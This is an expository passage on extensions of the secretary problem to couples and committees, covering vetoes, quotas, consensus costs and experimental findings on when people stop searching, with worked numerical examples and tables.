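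One option dominates another if both people prefer it. A and C are undominated, so neither person can do better than A or C without making the other worse off. One natural goal for a couple is to end up with any undominated option.

### Catching an undominated option

Suppose an agent who knows both people's tastes searches on their behalf. The flats arrive as applicants do in the classical problem, but the agent succeeds by taking any flat that is undominated among all n. Freij and Wästlund (2010), in *Partially ordered secretaries*, proved that the agent can succeed with probability at least 1/e, however the two rankings are related. Their strategy relies on each flat arriving at a random time between 0 and 1, as in the problem with an unknown number of applicants.

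1. Give each flat a random number when it arrives.
2. After each arrival, start with the flat that has the lowest number so far. If other flats dominate it, move to the one with the lowest number among those. Repeat this until no flat seen so far dominates the current one, and call that flat the leader.
3. Refuse everything until time 1/e, then take the first flat that becomes the leader on arrival.

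Leaders play the same role here as records did for a single employer. Exactly one of the first k flats is the leader among them, and it is equally likely to be in any of the k positions. The kth flat therefore leads on arrival with probability 1/k, which is also the probability that the kth applicant is a record.

Each undominated flat has some chance μ of being the leader once all n flats have arrived. Freij and Wästlund show that its chance of leading when it arrives is at least μ. The argument for the single employer's clock rule then applies here too, so the agent takes this flat with probability at least μ/e. The final leader is always undominated, so the values of μ for the undominated flats add to 1, and the agent's overall chance of success is at least 1/e.

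John Preater had found the first guarantee of this kind in 1999, with a probability of 1/8, and others had raised it to slightly above 1/4. No guarantee can be higher than 1/e, because if the two people agree completely, the agent faces the classical problem.

Disagreement usually makes the agent's task easier, since more options are acceptable. *The Secretary Problem on an Unknown Poset* (Garrod and Morris, 2011) covers the case where the agent knows that k options are undominated and that any group of more than k options includes one that dominates another. The guaranteed chance of success then rises to (1/k)^(1/(k − 1)), which is 1/2 for k = 2, 0.577 for k = 3 and 0.774 for k = 10. The hardest case is k separate pools, where options from different pools can't be compared.

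The employer who would be happy with either the best lawyer or the best accountant has two such pools. Ramsey and colleagues calculated that her best chance of success is 0.588 with five applicants in each pool and 0.505 with 100 in each, and that it approaches 1/2 as the pools grow. If she has seen equal numbers from two pools of 100, she should accept a record once she has seen 51 from each.

If the two people's rankings are unrelated, the chance of success approaches 1 as n grows. The undominated options can be counted by listing all n in her order of preference. The jth is undominated if he prefers it to all j − 1 options above it, which has probability 1/j. The expected number of undominated options, M, is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about 5.2 for 100 options. Cristi, Kong and Zhang (2026), in *The Pareto Secretary Problem*, proved that the agent's chance of failure under the best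 rule is close to 2/(M ln M) for very large n. This chance falls slowly because M grows slowly, reaching only about 14 for a million options.

If the two people rank the options in exactly opposite orders, all n options are undominated, so the agent is certain to succeed by taking any flat. The 1/e guarantee is still true but useless here, because it doesn't distinguish between the flat she likes best, the flat he likes best and one in the middle. To say more about this case, we need to know how much each person gains from each rank and what they will agree to.

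### Opposite preferences

Suppose Nina wants to live as near to the city centre as possible and Paul wants to live as far from it as possible. Dutta (2016), in *Joint Search with No Information*, showed that a couple like this may take the first flat they see. His theorem has these conditions:

- N options arrive in random order, and the search ends only if both people accept one. They can't go back to an option they have refused, and if they refuse all N, both get nothing.
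- They see only relative ranks. Nina and Paul learn whether each flat is nearer the centre than the earlier ones, but not how far out flats usually are.
- They rank the options in opposite ways, and every option is worth something to both.
- Their preferences are convex, which means that the difference between neighbouring ranks is larger near the top of a person's own ranking. For Nina, moving from second best to best matters more than moving from worst to second worst.
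- They are patient. Each discounts later payoffs, but only slightly.

Under these conditions, both people accept the first option in every subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a pair of plans in which each person, at every point, does the best they can from then on, given the other's plan. The two vote one after the other. If they voted at the same time, each might refuse every option just because the other would.

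Suppose there are three flats. The nearest is worth 9 to Nina, the middle one 3 and the farthest 1. For Paul the values are 1, 3 and 9. If they reach the third flat, both accept it, because otherwise they get nothing. It is equally likely to be the nearest, the middle or the farthest, so before seeing it each expects (9 + 3 + 1)/3 = 4.33.

When they see the second flat, they know only whether it is nearer or farther than the first. If it is nearer, it has a 2/3 chance of being the nearest of all three and is otherwise the middle one. On average, it is worth (2/3)(9) + (1/3)(3) = 7 to Nina, but only (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(3) = 1.67 to Paul.

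| What happens at the second flat | Nina expects | Paul expects |
|---|---|---|
| They accept it, and it is the nearer of the two | 7 | 1.67 |
| They accept it, and it is the farther of the two | 1.67 | 7 |
| They refuse it and go on | 4.33 | 4.33 |

Whichever kind of flat the second one is, one of the couple refuses it. They therefore know from the start that refusing the first flat means waiting for the third. The first flat, like the third, is equally likely to have any rank, so both flats are worth 4.33 on average to each partner. The couple take the first because it comes sooner.

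### Why they never agree later

Dutta's proof for any N follows the same steps. An option the two choosers know nothing about is worth the average of all N payoffs, whether it comes first or last. They accept the last option if they reach it, so each of them can get this average, minus a small loss from the delay, by refusing every earlier option. The remaining step is to show that every option between the first and the last is worth less than the average to at least one of them.

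One of them strongly dislikes any option near either end of the ranking so far, so the option most likely to please both is in the middle. Suppose there are four flats, worth 27, 9, 3 and 1 to Nina and 1, 3, 9 and 27 to Paul, and the third flat they see ranks between the first two. It is equally likely to end up second or third of the four, so it is worth (9 + 3)/2 = 6 to each of them. The fourth flat is equally likely to have any rank, so it is worth (27 + 9 + 3 + 1)/4 = 10 to each on average. With the fourth flat, each is as likely to get their least favourite as their favourite, but both prefer this gamble to a safe compromise because their values are convex, with the favourite worth much more than the rest.

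When Nina and Paul have seen an odd number of options, both refuse an option that ranks exactly in the middle. Nina refuses any option she ranks below the middle, and Paul refuses any option she ranks above it. When the number is even, there is no exact middle, and each refuses any option in the half they like less. As a result, at least one of them refuses each option from the second to the next-to-last.

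A single employer refuses early applicants in order to learn, but learning prevents Nina and Paul from agreeing. They have the same expectations of the first flat because neither knows how it compares with any other. As soon as they can compare flats, one of them has a reason to refuse.

### What they lose by stopping

Dutta calls the outcome inefficient. He compares the couple with one person who values each option at a weighted average of the two payoffs. By this measure, she never does worse than the couple, because she can always accept the first option, and she usually does better by searching.

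With three flats, whether the single chooser gains by being patient depends on the weights. If Nina's payoffs count three times as much as Paul's, the flats are worth 7, 3 and 3 to the single chooser. She gets 3 from any flat and 4 more from the nearest one, so she faces the classical problem with three applicants. If she is patient, she gets the nearest flat with probability 1/2 and expects 3 + 4 × 1/2 = 5.0, compared with 4.33 if she takes the first flat.

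If the two count equally, the flats are worth 5, 3 and 5. She wants to avoid the middle flat, but can't tell which one it is until she has seen all three. When she must decide on a flat, it has a one-third chance of being the middle one, so she expects 4.33 whether or not she searches.

Only Nina benefits from the gain with unequal weights. Under the rule that gives the single chooser 5.0, Nina expects 5.67 and Paul expects 3.0, so Paul would rather take the first flat. No search plan for three flats could make both of them better off, because none raises their equally weighted average.

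With four flats, both people do worse by stopping at the first than they could by agreeing to continue. Suppose they could bind themselves to refuse the first two, accept the third if it is the nearest or farthest so far, and otherwise take the fourth. If they accept the third flat, it is worth 22.5 to the person who likes it and 1.5 to the other. Each is equally likely to be the person who likes it, so it is worth 12 to each on average. They accept it with probability 2/3 and otherwise get 10 on average from the fourth, so each expects (2/3)(12) + (1/3)(10) = 11.33, compared with 10 from the first flat. Even tossing a coin and letting the winner run the whole search would give each of them 10.33 on average. But without a binding agreement, whoever disliked the third flat would refuse it.

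### When the result fails

The result also depends on the shape of the preferences. Suppose the four flats are worth 10, 9, 7 and 1 to Nina and the reverse to Paul, so that both mainly want to avoid their least favourite. A third flat that ranks between the first two is now worth (9 + 7)/2 = 8 to each on average, while the fourth is worth only 6.75. Both accept the compromise if it appears, which raises the value of searching to 7.17, so if they are patient they refuse the first flat. Dutta considers convex preferences natural when the stakes are high at the top and low at the bottom, as they might be when two investors choose one of several competing start-ups. Most earlier work on joint search assumed preferences closer to concave.

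What they know about the market matters just as much. Suppose both can see each flat's location, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A flat at x is worth x² to Nina and (1 − x)² to Paul, so their preferences are still opposite and convex. An unseen flat is worth 1/3 to each on average. If they are patient, Nina refuses any flat with x below about 0.58, and Paul refuses any with x above about 0.42. No flat satisfies both, so they refuse everything until the last one. They can disagree about even the first flat because they can see its location.

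In Dutta's model, full information can turn the shortest possible search into the longest. He notes that most real searches fall between full information and none. A couple choosing a job and a town together may know how salaries are distributed but not how pleasant the workplaces are. If the salaries on offer hardly differ, the workplace may determine their choice even if they care more about money, and their search will look more like the case with no information.

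The theorem also applies to larger groups if an option needs the consent of two members with opposite preferences. Most committees don't give individual members a veto, and their members' preferences are rarely completely opposed.

### Two selectors who value different skills

Suppose two selectors want to hire one person. The first cares only about typing and the second only about IT. Each candidate's scores in the two skills are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and both selectors see both scores. The selectors' interests differ without being opposed, since some candidates are good at both skills.

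*A Bilateral Sequential Game for Sums of Bivariate Random Variables* (Sakaguchi, 1978) analyzes the case where both selectors must accept. Each selector accepts if the candidate's score in their own skill is higher than their continuation value v, so the candidate is chosen only if both scores are higher than v. With two candidates, v is 0.5 at the first interview. Both scores are above 0.5 with probability 1/4, and each then averages 0.75, so each selector expects (1/4)(0.75) + (3/4)(0.5) = 0.5625. A lone selector with two candidates would expect 0.625. The difference is larger with ten candidates, where each of the two selectors expects 0.733 and a lone selector would expect 0.861.

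It makes no difference who votes first in this game. A refusal costs nothing, so neither selector cares who makes it.

### Limited vetoes

The order of voting starts to matter if each selector can refuse only a limited number of candidates. In Sakaguchi's example, each selector has one refusal, so they must hire the third candidate if they have refused the first two. The search ends if both accept the first candidate. If either refuses, that selector has no refusal left but the other still does.

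Suppose the first candidate is poor at both skills. If the typing selector votes first and refuses, she uses up her only refusal, has to accept whatever the IT selector chooses, and expects 0.5. If she accepts, the IT selector will refuse, so the typing selector keeps her own refusal and expects 0.625. She should therefore accept a candidate she doesn't want. Overall, the first voter expects 5/8, or 0.625, and the second expects 19/32, or 0.594.

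In *Analysis and Design of Selection Committees*, Alpern and Gal (2009) found the same tactic in a game with more candidates and more vetoes. The selectors first say yes or no in turn. One yes is enough to hire the candidate, unless the selector who said no uses a veto. A selector may say yes to a candidate she doesn't want to make the other selector use up a veto.

They also asked how many vetoes the firm should allow if it wants the best candidates by its own standard. They found that more vetoes lead to better hires if candidates' skills are uniformly distributed, but to worse hires under at least one other distribution.

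Vetoes can harm both the firm and the selectors. Suppose some candidates are specialists, worth 10 to one selector and 0 to the other, and the rest are all-rounders, worth 4 to each. Each selector values half of the specialists at 10, a candidate's value to the firm is the sum of the two selectors' values, and many candidates are available. Without vetoes, each selector expects 5 from the next specialist, so both refuse all-rounders and the firm gets a specialist worth 10. With unlimited vetoes, each selector blocks the other's specialists, and they can agree only on an all-rounder, who is worth 8 to the firm and gives each selector 4 instead of an average of 5.

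Alpern, Gal and Solan (2010) studied a related game in *A Sequential Selection Game with Vetoes* and found that a selector sometimes wants the other to have an extra veto, and would even give away one of her own.

A firm could also give selectors a third way to vote. In *Design of Search by Committees*, Wu studies rules under which each member can veto, approve or recommend the present option. The committee takes it if nobody vetoes and at least one member recommends it. Approving lets a member show that an option is tolerable without claiming that it is good. Wu shows that by choosing at random among simple rules of this kind, a designer can achieve any feasible combination of payoffs.

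### Split votes and the pressure to agree

In many organisations, a split vote goes to somebody higher up. Alpern and Baston (2016) model this in *The Secretary Problem with a Selection Committee* by having the firm hire a candidate with probability p when the two selectors disagree. The selectors vote at the same time, and the firm automatically hires the last candidate if they get that far.

The table uses their formula and Sakaguchi's results to compare voting rules by the score each selector can expect in their own skill.

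| Candidates | One yes is enough (p = 1) | A coin toss settles split votes (p = 1/2) | Both must say yes (p = 0) | A lone selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.597 | 0.604 | 0.695 |
| 6 | 0.613 | 0.641 | 0.679 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.733 | 0.861 |
| Limit | 0.618 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |

If both must agree, they can wait for somebody who is excellent at both skills, and with enough candidates they will find one. If one yes is enough, each selector may have to accept the other's favourite, so even an endless supply of candidates is little better than six. As the number of candidates grows, each selector's expected score approaches a limit of (√5 − 1)/2, the golden mean. When both must agree, the limit is 1, but even a small chance of losing a split vote lowers it considerably, to 0.79 if p is 0.1.

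Alpern and Baston then add pressure to conform. A selector who votes against a candidate the firm hires anyway incurs a consensus cost c. Voting yes carries no such cost, because firms like to tell new employees that the choice was unanimous but have no reason to tell rejected candidates the same.

Suppose a candidate has score x in a selector's own skill. If the other selector votes no, this selector should vote yes when x is above the continuation value v, as before. If the other votes yes, a no vote gives p(x − c) + (1 − p)v on average, while a yes vote gives x. Voting yes is better when

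x > v − pc/(1 − p).

Each selector therefore has two thresholds, v and a lower one. She votes for anyone above v, and for anyone between the two only if the other selector is keen. With p = 1/2, c = 0.1 and one more candidate to come, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.5. She votes for a typist who scores 0.45 only if that typist is also good at IT. If both scores are between the thresholds, there is a second equilibrium in which both vote yes, but both selectors prefer the equilibrium in which both vote no.

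If the consensus cost is high enough, the lower threshold falls to zero and every decision is unanimous. But the selectors are then no more demanding than if one yes were enough to accept a candidate, because neither ever opposes a candidate the other wants.

A smaller cost affects the selectors and the firm differently. Suppose there are two candidates, p is 1/2, and the firm values the average of the two skills but doesn't bear the consensus cost. The results are:

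| Consensus cost | Each selector expects | The firm expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.25 | 0.5547 | 0.5703 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

The firm gains at first because the selectors stop blocking some candidates it wants. A candidate whom one selector wants scores 0.75 on average in that selector's skill. If the other score is just below 0.5, the average of the two is about 0.62, which is better than the 0.5 the firm can expect from the next candidate. As the cost rises, the selectors stop blocking weaker candidates too. At c = 0.25 the lower threshold is 0.25, and a candidate who scores 0.75 and 0.25 averages 0.5, no better than the firm can expect from the next one. Raising the cost further makes the firm's hires worse.

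In a very large field with p = 1/2, each selector's expected payoff falls from 0.667 without a consensus cost to a low of about 0.610 as the cost c rises, then recovers only to 0.618. The payoff falls at first because the selectors sometimes incur the cost. As c rises further, each benefits more from the other's giving way, and at c = 0.5 neither incurs the cost because they no longer dissent.

Alpern and Baston proved for p = 1/2 that a small consensus cost helps the firm whenever there is more than one candidate, although their calculations suggest that the best cost gets smaller as the number of candidates grows. Changing the voting rule can help the firm much more. With ten candidates and no consensus cost, the firm can expect 0.733 if it requires both selectors to say yes, compared with 0.659 if it tosses a coin after a split vote.

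## A committee that needs a fixed number of votes

Many committees set a quota, such as three votes out of five, so that no member can hire or block a candidate alone. *Multi-Variate Stopping Problem with a Majority Rule* (Kurano, Yasuda and Nakagami, 1980) extended Sakaguchi's two-person game to larger groups with a quota. *Multi-Variate Stopping Problems with a Monotone Rule* (Yasuda, Nakagami and Kurano, 1982) then allowed any voting rule under which an extra yes vote never hurts a candidate.

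Yasuda and colleagues applied one such rule to the secretary problem. Three people rank the applicants independently, and each wants only their own favourite. They hire an applicant if the first person says yes, or if the second and third both do. As the number of applicants grows, the first person's chance of getting their favourite approaches 1/e, as if the other two had no vote. The other two can overrule the first only when both rank an applicant as the best so far. The probability of this at interview k is 1/k², so it rarely happens after the first few interviews.

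People with independent tastes rarely share a favourite, so a quota matters more if members also gain from candidates who are merely good. *Search by Committee* (Albrecht, Anderson and Vroman, 2007; published 2010) gives the standard model of this kind. A committee of N members needs M yes votes to hire. One candidate arrives in each period, and each member sees how much that candidate is worth to her. These values are independent draws from a distribution that everyone knows. The members then vote simultaneously. A payoff received one period later is worth only δ times as much, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1 and the same for everyone.

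The committee still fills one post and cannot recall a rejected candidate, and no order of arrival is more likely than another. The other four assumptions of the secretary problem do not hold. Several people decide, there is no last candidate, the members know the distribution of values, and each member gets the value of whoever the committee hires. Like a single employer with full information, the members need no learning phase. They also face the same situation in every period, so their thresholds never change.

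### The pivotal vote

A member's vote changes the outcome only if exactly M − 1 of her colleagues vote yes, which makes her the pivotal voter. If she then votes yes, she gets the candidate's value to her. If she votes no, she gets her continuation value δV, where V is what she expects at the start of a period. She should therefore vote yes when the candidate is worth more than δV to her. She learns nothing about that worth from her colleagues' votes because the members' values are independent.

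Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.8. A single searcher with threshold z takes any candidate above z and otherwise keeps searching, which is worth z to her, so she expects (1 + z²)/2 at the start of a period. Her threshold solves z = 0.8(1 + z²)/2, which gives z = 0.5.

Suppose a committee of five needs four votes to hire. If a member votes yes, the committee hires when at least three of her four colleagues also vote yes, which has probability (1 − z)⁴ + 4z(1 − z)³. If she votes no, it hires only when all four vote yes, which has probability (1 − z)⁴. Solving z = 0.8V with these probabilities gives a threshold of about 0.37. The table shows what a member can expect in each period.

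| What happens | Probability | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She votes yes and the committee hires | 33% | 0.69 |
| She votes yes and the committee refuses | 30% | 0.37 |
| She votes no and the committee hires | 6% | 0.19 |
| She votes no and the committee refuses | 31% | 0.37 |

The payoffs average 0.46, and 0.8 times this is again 0.37. The committee hires with probability 0.39 in each period, compared with 0.5 for the single searcher. Its members are less demanding than she is, but they see 2.6 candidates on average, while she sees two.

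Albrecht and colleagues give slightly different figures for this example: a threshold of about 0.39 and a hiring probability of about 0.36. Their formula treats four of the five members as certain to have voted yes and the fifth as free to vote either way. The formula therefore makes hiring look too attractive, because it implies that over 60% of hires are unanimous when the true share is about 25%. The committee searches longer than the single searcher with either set of figures.

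### Two ways members harm each other

A committee may refuse a candidate a member wanted or hire one she opposed. In the example, each member loses about 0.09 per period on average from unwanted refusals and about 0.01 from unwanted hires.

These harms explain why a committee member is always less demanding than a single searcher. The single searcher could put herself in a member's position by inventing four colleagues, giving them random votes and obeying the result. She does better by deciding alone, so her continuation value and threshold are both higher than a member's. Albrecht and colleagues point out that this holds even if members have similar tastes, as long as their tastes are not identical.

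Whether the committee also searches longer depends on its patience. Members of a very impatient committee accept almost anyone, and a quota of four out of five lets the committee hire despite one objection. With δ = 0.2, it hires the first candidate with probability 92%, compared with 90% for a single searcher. A very patient single searcher holds out for a value close to 1, and her average search grows without limit as δ approaches 1. The committee's threshold never exceeds 0.81, because its members know it will sometimes hire a candidate they dislike. Its average search therefore never exceeds about 177 candidates. Albrecht and colleagues proved that any committee with a quota short of unanimity finishes sooner than a single searcher if δ is low enough or high enough.

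### When more variety makes a committee worse off

A single searcher benefits when candidates' values become more spread out around the same average, because the best candidates get better and she can refuse the worst. The same change may leave a committee worse off.

Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which two members must both say yes and δ is 0.65. The threshold is δ times what a member expects to get, so a lower threshold means she is worse off.

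| Values are uniform between | Committee's threshold | Single searcher's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 and 3.5 | 1.22 | 1.38 |

With the wider range, a candidate both members accept is worth 2.36 to each on average, up from 2.12. But the chance that both accept a given candidate falls from 77% to 58%, because one member more often wants a candidate the other refuses. They lose more from the longer wait than they gain from better hires. A single searcher's chance of accepting also falls, from 84% to 71%, but only because she chooses to refuse more candidates.

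### How many votes to require

Raising the quota reduces unwanted hires but increases unwanted refusals. For five members with uniform values and δ = 0.8, the best quota is three votes, although one or two would be almost as good.

| Votes needed | Each member's threshold | Chance of hiring in a period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.402 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.409 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.410 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.372 | 39% |
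| 5 | 0.280 | 19% |

Albrecht and colleagues compare two quotas by looking at the candidates who would pass under one and fail under the other. Raising the quota from M to M + 1 excludes only candidates with exactly M yes votes, so it helps if these candidates are worth less to the average member than continuing the search. With uniform values, they are worth z/2 + M/(2N) on average, so the members should raise the quota exactly when z is greater than M/N. In the table, the threshold z with two votes is 0.409, just above 2/5, so three votes are better than two. With three votes it is 0.410, well below 3/5, so four votes are worse than three.

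More patient members have higher thresholds, so their best quota is higher too. Albrecht and colleagues proved that for a committee of any given size, unanimity is best if δ is close enough to 1. Very patient members lose almost nothing by waiting, so if they require all but one of the votes, their continuation value is close to the average value of the candidates they hire. Some of those candidates please everyone, so the ones who displease one member are worth less than average. The members therefore gain by refusing these candidates, which means requiring unanimity.

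The necessary patience rises very quickly with the size of the committee. For uniform values, the comparison of z with M/N gives these limits:

| Members | Unanimity is best if δ is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.991 |
| 4 | 0.9993 |
| 5 | 0.99996 |

A committee of five that sees one candidate a week should require unanimity only if a year's delay costs it less than about 0.2% of the value of a hire.

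For large committees, Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, found that unanimity is not the best rule. In their model, a candidate's value to a member is the sum of a quality that everyone sees in the same way and a personal component that differs from member to member. Suppose the common quality is uniform between −1 and 3 and the personal component is uniform between −1 and 1. If the committee is very large and its members are patient, each member can expect the following:

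| Share of votes needed | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.5 |
| One half | 3 |
| Three quarters | 2.5 |
| All | 2 |

In a large committee, about half the members have a positive personal component for any candidate. Under simple majority, a candidate therefore passes when their common quality exceeds the members' continuation value, and patient members can wait for a quality close to 3. Under unanimity, some member's personal component is always close to −1. Even a candidate of the highest quality is worth only about 2 to that member, so no candidate can pass while the continuation value is above 2. The committee waits so long for a candidate everyone accepts that the delay reduces each member's expected payoff to 2.

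A quota of one quarter gives the same payoff as a quota of three quarters, though for a different reason. The committee hires quickly, but its members accept mediocre candidates because they fear that a minority will soon hire someone worse.

The two results are compatible because Albrecht and colleagues fix the size of the committee and then make its members more patient, while Compte and Jehiel let the committee grow first. The case against unanimity also depends on members having no control over which candidates appear. Compte and Jehiel show that if members were instead dividing money and could offer each other larger or smaller shares, unanimity would be best even for a large group.

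In the best-known models of juries, by contrast, unanimity is the worst quota for a large group. Jurors all want the correct verdict but have different evidence, so each can learn something from how the others vote. Committee members with private values already know what a candidate is worth to them, so they don't lose information they need under any quota.

### Which members matter

If members have different ideal outcomes, the quota also affects whose preferences count. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *Bargaining and Majority Rules*, found that when proposals differ in only one dimension, at most two members determine the outcome, whatever the quota. When proposals differ in many dimensions, every member has some influence.

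In *Bargaining over Randomly Generated Offers*, Compte and Jehiel (2004) identified the two members for the one-dimensional case. Suppose five patient members are choosing an office site along a straight road, and sites become available at random. The members' ideal sites are at kilometres 0, 1, 3, 4 and 10. The members all dislike distance from their ideal site in the same way, and each extra kilometre bothers them at least as much as the one before.

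| Votes needed | Members who determine the outcome | Where the office goes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Those at 0 and 10 | Near kilometre 5 |
| 4 | Those at 1 and 4 | Near kilometre 2.5 |
| 3 | The one at 3 | Near kilometre 3 |

Under unanimity, the members accept only a narrow range of sites around kilometre 5. The member at 0 is the most reluctant to accept the upper end of this range, and the member at 10 is the most reluctant to accept the lower end. The other three can also veto a site, but they care less about differences within the range and would rather not wait. Moving the ideal site of the member at 3 to kilometre 6 would not change which sites the committee accepts.

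With a quota of four, the accepted range lies around kilometre 2.5. The members at 1, 3 and 4 accept every site in it. The member at 0 accepts the half nearer to 0 and the member at 10 accepts the other half, so every site in the range gets at least four votes. With a quota of three, the median member's ideal site is also the Condorcet winner, the site that a majority prefers to each other site in a one-on-one vote.

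In two dimensions there may be no such site. Compte and Jehiel consider three members whose ideal sites are the corners of an equilateral triangle. If two votes are enough, no member can expect a result better than the centre of the triangle, so each accepts any site at least as close to her as the centre. Many sites satisfy two members, and the first of these to come up is chosen. Even very patient members can't narrow the outcome to a small area, so it depends partly on luck.

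Unanimity does narrow the choice to the area around the centre, but the group must then wait for a site there, and the loss from waiting grows quickly with the number of members. In Compte and Jehiel's model, a group receives random proposals for dividing a fixed sum of money. If δ is 0.9999 and everyone must agree, their equations imply that delay destroys about 1% of the money's value for two members, 10% for four and 38% for ten. With any lower quota, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ as the members become more patient.

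Control over proposals also matters more under unanimity. Suppose one member occasionally chooses the proposal and the other proposals are random. Compte and Jehiel show that if everyone is very patient, this member gets nearly everything. The group almost never accepts a random proposal, but she can always design one that the others are barely willing to accept, so nearly every agreement is her own proposal. Under a lower quota she can't take everything, because the others can agree on random proposals without her.

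Differences in patience can also let one member decide for the group. In Ferguson's *Selection by Committee*, members pay a cost for each candidate instead of discounting the future. Suppose two members must agree, their values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and each candidate costs the first member 0.1 and the second 0.2. The first member searches as if she were alone and accepts only candidates she values above 2.30. The second accepts anyone the first wants, because waiting is too expensive. After costs, the first member's expected value is 2.30 and the second's is −1.

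Ferguson also found committees in which either member could control the choice. In one example, each member loses 1/8 for every candidate they see. The first member's values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the second values a candidate at 1 with probability 1/6 and at 0 otherwise. If the second accepts everyone, the first waits for a value above 1/2 and expects a net payoff of 0.5, while the second expects −0.08. If the first accepts everyone, the second waits for a candidate worth 1 and expects 0.25, while the first expects −0.25. In both cases, each member's plan is the best response to the other's, so the model doesn't determine which member accepts everyone.

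### Seeing several candidates at a time

Many academic departments interview a group of candidates before they vote. Luxen and Rachidi (2020), in *Committee Search Design*, studied committees that see K candidates in each period and hire one or reject them all. Each member votes for her favourite of the K if that person is above her threshold, and otherwise votes to keep searching. The quota is more than half the members, and each further period of search costs a fixed amount that may depend on K.

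A single searcher gains nothing from seeing several candidates at once unless this lowers the cost per candidate, because seeing them one at a time lets her stop as soon as she finds a good one and avoid paying for the rest. The same is true of a committee that requires unanimity. But Luxen and Rachidi proved that under every quota short of unanimity, seeing more candidates at a time makes the members better off if search costs are low enough, even if larger groups of candidates cost more per candidate.

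Consider a committee of three that needs two votes, with uniform values between 0 and 1 and negligible search costs. Solving their model for this case gives the following results:

| Candidates seen at a time | Each member expects | Candidates seen on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.723 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 0.751 | 16 |

When candidates come one at a time, a member votes for anyone she values above 0.707, and the candidates she votes for are worth 0.85 to her on average. When they come in groups of five, she votes either for her favourite or for no one, and the candidates she votes for are worth 0.90 to her on average. The committee then hires only when at least two members have the same favourite, which takes longer but gives a better result.

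A single searcher with negligible costs can get a value close to 1 by raising her threshold, so she has nothing to gain from comparing candidates side by side. On a three-member committee, a member who raises her threshold can't stop the other two from hiring someone she dislikes, but seeing candidates in groups makes all three members more selective.

The number of candidates they see more than triples between the first and last rows of the table, so the gain disappears if seeing each candidate is expensive. Luxen and Rachidi cite studies of French firms which found that hiring costs for skilled, long-term jobs are fairly small and rise less than proportionally with the number of people hired. If the cost of seeing candidates follows the same pattern, interviewing them in groups should also help committees that require unanimity.

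A committee that can't change how candidates arrive can get the same effect by voting less often. If one candidate comes each week and stays available until the vote, a committee that votes every five weeks chooses from five at a time.

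## How people and committees behave in experiments

When people play the secretary problem in a laboratory, they usually stop too soon. Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport found this in 1997 with players who saw only relative ranks, and other experimenters have often found the same.

Seale and Rapoport found no improvement with practice, which isn't surprising, because stopping a little too soon barely reduces the chance of success. With 40 applicants, rejecting the first ten instead of the optimal 15 lowers it only from 37.6% to 35.6%, and a player would hardly notice losing one extra game in fifty.

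### Learning over repeated games

People improve if they can learn what a good option looks like. Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues put a version of the problem online for *Learning When to Stop Searching* (2019), and 6,537 people played 48,336 games. Each game had 7 or 15 boxes containing different amounts of money. Players opened the boxes one at a time and won only if they stopped at the largest amount. They saw the actual amounts, which came from one of three distributions that stayed the same across each player's games. Players were not told the distribution and received no money for winning.

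A player who knows the distribution can win up to 62.2% of games with 7 boxes and 59.9% with 15. A player who uses only ranks can win at most 41.4% and 38.9%. People did worse than the ranks-only rate in their first game, matched it by about their second, and with more practice came within five to ten percentage points of the best rate for a known distribution. People who played at least seven games improved by a similar amount, so the improvement wasn't just because weaker players quit.

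For comparison, Goldstein and colleagues simulated a player with a perfect memory who knew the best thresholds as percentiles but had to learn the distribution from the boxes. This player needed up to seven games to reach the maximum. People came fairly close to that pace, even though winning and losing can be misleading feedback. For example, those who stopped too late in their first game but won anyway tended to stop late again in the second, though this effect had disappeared by the fifth.

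In their first game, players sometimes stopped too early and sometimes too late. They stopped about 25% of the time at amounts below the best threshold, and never more than about 75% of the time at amounts above it. Over the first eight games they opened slightly fewer boxes, and the mistake that declined fastest was stopping after they had already passed up the largest amount. So these players, unlike those who see only ranks, mainly had to learn to stop sooner.

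Several earlier experiments also showed people the values, over 40 to 120 games each, and found no learning. The experimenters had told the players that the values were spread evenly between 0 and 100, so the players had no distribution to learn. This suggests that people learn about the options more easily than they learn when to stop. An employer who has hired fifty people may know what a good applicant looks like and still stop searching too early in an unfamiliar market.

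### Why people stop too soon

One explanation for stopping early is that searching is tedious. Even slight tedium changes the best rule. If each interview costs the employer 0.7% of what hiring the best applicant is worth to her, she should refuse the first ten of 40 applicants instead of the first 15. For a $10 prize, that is seven cents an interview. A player who stops early may therefore be making no mistake, but the experimenter can't directly observe how tedious the player finds the search.

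Another explanation is that people misjudge the applicants. When asked to estimate how good applicants were, players tended to overrate the early ones and give too little weight to those still to come. This would make an early record look more valuable than it is.

Random mistakes can also shorten searches, even if players are equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose an employer with 40 applicants follows the best rule but makes the wrong decision on one record in ten. Her average search falls from 30 interviews to 23. The first 15 applicants include 3.3 records on average and the other 25 only one, so she has more chances to hire too early than too late, and a mistaken hire ends the search at once.

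Risk aversion is a poor explanation for how people play the classical game. The player either wins or loses, so even a very risk-averse player should want the highest chance of winning. Risk aversion can matter when the payoff depends on how good the chosen option is.

People can also search too much, and none of these explanations rules that out. In *Consumer Sequential Search* (2003), Zwick, Rapoport and colleagues charged players a fixed amount for each further option and sometimes let them go back to an earlier one. Players searched too much or too little depending on the options and the cost. They may have a rough idea of how long a search should last and adjust it too little when the conditions change.

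### Three-person committees

In a committee, the best threshold also depends on the voting rule and on how much the members agree. *Voting Rules in Sequential Search by Committees* (Mak, Seale and colleagues, 2019) tested both. Committees of three considered up to 40 options and voted anonymously on each, with members seeing only their own relative ranks. Depending on the voting rule, an option needed one, two or three yes votes to be accepted. A committee that reached the last option had to accept it. Each committee played 30 games.

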